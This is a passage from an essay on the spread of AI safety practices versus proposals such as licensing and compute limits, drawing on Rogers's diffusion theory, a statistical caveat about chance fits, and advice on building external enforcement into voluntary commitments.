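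The column on the number of adopters, for example, depends on how Congress is counted. The table treats Congress as many adopters because members of both houses have to agree, but it could reasonably be treated as one. Licensing, an American limit on compute and an American ban would then change from no to yes. Four of the five proposals would share the feature with all four practices, and the column would no longer be one of the two that best separate the practices from the proposals.

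A feature could also separate the adopted practices from the other proposals fairly well by chance. There are 126 ways to distribute five yeses among nine cases, and in five of them all four adopted practices get a yes. A meaningless feature with five yeses would therefore fit as well as cost does about 4% of the time. A researcher who tried twenty such features, all unrelated to one another, would have about a 56% chance of finding at least one that fit this well.

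Predictions are the best protection against hindsight. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. Any other developer could do the same on its own, would need little to start, and could copy Anthropic's terms. The features therefore predict that a second leading developer will do so before Congress enacts a licence, a compute limit or a ban. Congress is slow, so this prediction is easy and getting it right would prove little, but getting it wrong would be a good reason to stop using the features.

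### Spreading and helping

Rogers's most disturbing example of a successful innovation was bottle feeding. In the 1960s and 1970s, companies advertised infant formula heavily to poor parents in Latin America, Africa and Asia, and in many countries more than half of babies came to be bottle-fed. Many families had no clean water to mix with the formula and could not afford enough of it. Bottle feeding became a major cause of diarrhoea, which was killing large numbers of infants.

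An AI safety practice could spread widely and do no good, or do harm by reassuring people that someone is handling the problem. A better test than the number of adopters is whether the practice changed what a company did, as when Anthropic built safeguards against biological weapons or OpenAI suspended some of its training. Even a changed decision is only indirect evidence of lower risk, because nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe before and after it.

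There is also reason to expect widespread practices to be weak, since companies and governments choose which measures to adopt and prefer those that require little of them and don't reduce their power. The measures most likely to prevent a catastrophe may be the ones that would stop a powerful company from doing something profitable. If so, this selection excludes the measures that would help most. Companies also influence which measures anyone considers. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues (2025), who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can draw attention to some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research.

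Defenders of modest measures reply that strict ones need skills and institutions that take time to develop. A licensing agency would need people who can test a model, and Britain's institute already employs some. Rogers thought that an innovation that fits easily with existing practice can prepare people for others that fit less well. Political strategists call dividing a large reform into small steps "salami tactics." Karnofsky's view that regulators prefer to require what companies already do is a version of the same idea.

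The reply is convincing about testing. Governments and evaluators can now run tests that hardly anyone outside the companies could run in 2022, and any stricter system would need that ability. The reply is much less convincing about promises to stop. Writing those promises down helped Europe to require something similar, but California and New York refused to do so, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise. Rogers also warned that when one innovation fails, people become more suspicious of the next. Some researchers who had relied on Anthropic's promise now say that voluntary commitments are worth very little.

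The next attempt to pass a strict law could provide further evidence. The modest practices will have produced something useful if the law's drafters use the institutes' tests and staff, but the critics will have been right if opponents successfully argue that voluntary frameworks make the law unnecessary.

### Choosing what to attempt

Someone deciding what to work on should multiply a proposal's chance of adoption by the good it would do. Suppose one measure has a 60% chance of adoption and would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1%, while another has a 3% chance and would reduce it by 30%. The expected reductions are 0.6% and 0.9%, so the second is the better choice even though it is twenty times less likely to be adopted. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but they show why knowing which practices have spread is not enough to decide what to attempt.

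The record is more useful for deciding how to get a measure adopted. Anyone who wants to do that within a year or two should probably write a version that one organization can start using with little effort, find someone there who wants it, and finish the text before the next surge of attention. All four practices had most of these advantages when they spread. The evidence for this advice is weak, but it is enough because the advice is easy to follow.

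The advice about what happens later deserves more confidence because several separate cases support it. A measure spreads more easily if it demands little at first, but that does not protect it once it becomes a burden. With OpenAI's pledge of computing power, Anthropic's promise to pause and the missing Seoul frameworks, the company that stood to lose by keeping its word also decided whether to keep it. A proposal should therefore specify from the beginning who outside the company will judge whether it has kept its word, and what follows if it has not. Some companies will refuse those terms, so the proposal may spread more slowly.

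This comparison is not a good reason to give up on measures that need many governments to act together. It includes only a few such measures, and most of them failed before 2026, when politicians and AI companies showed less interest in shared limits. Anyone who believes that only a treaty would be enough should keep working on one, and could start with a part that a single government can build alone, such as a reliable way to inspect a data centre.
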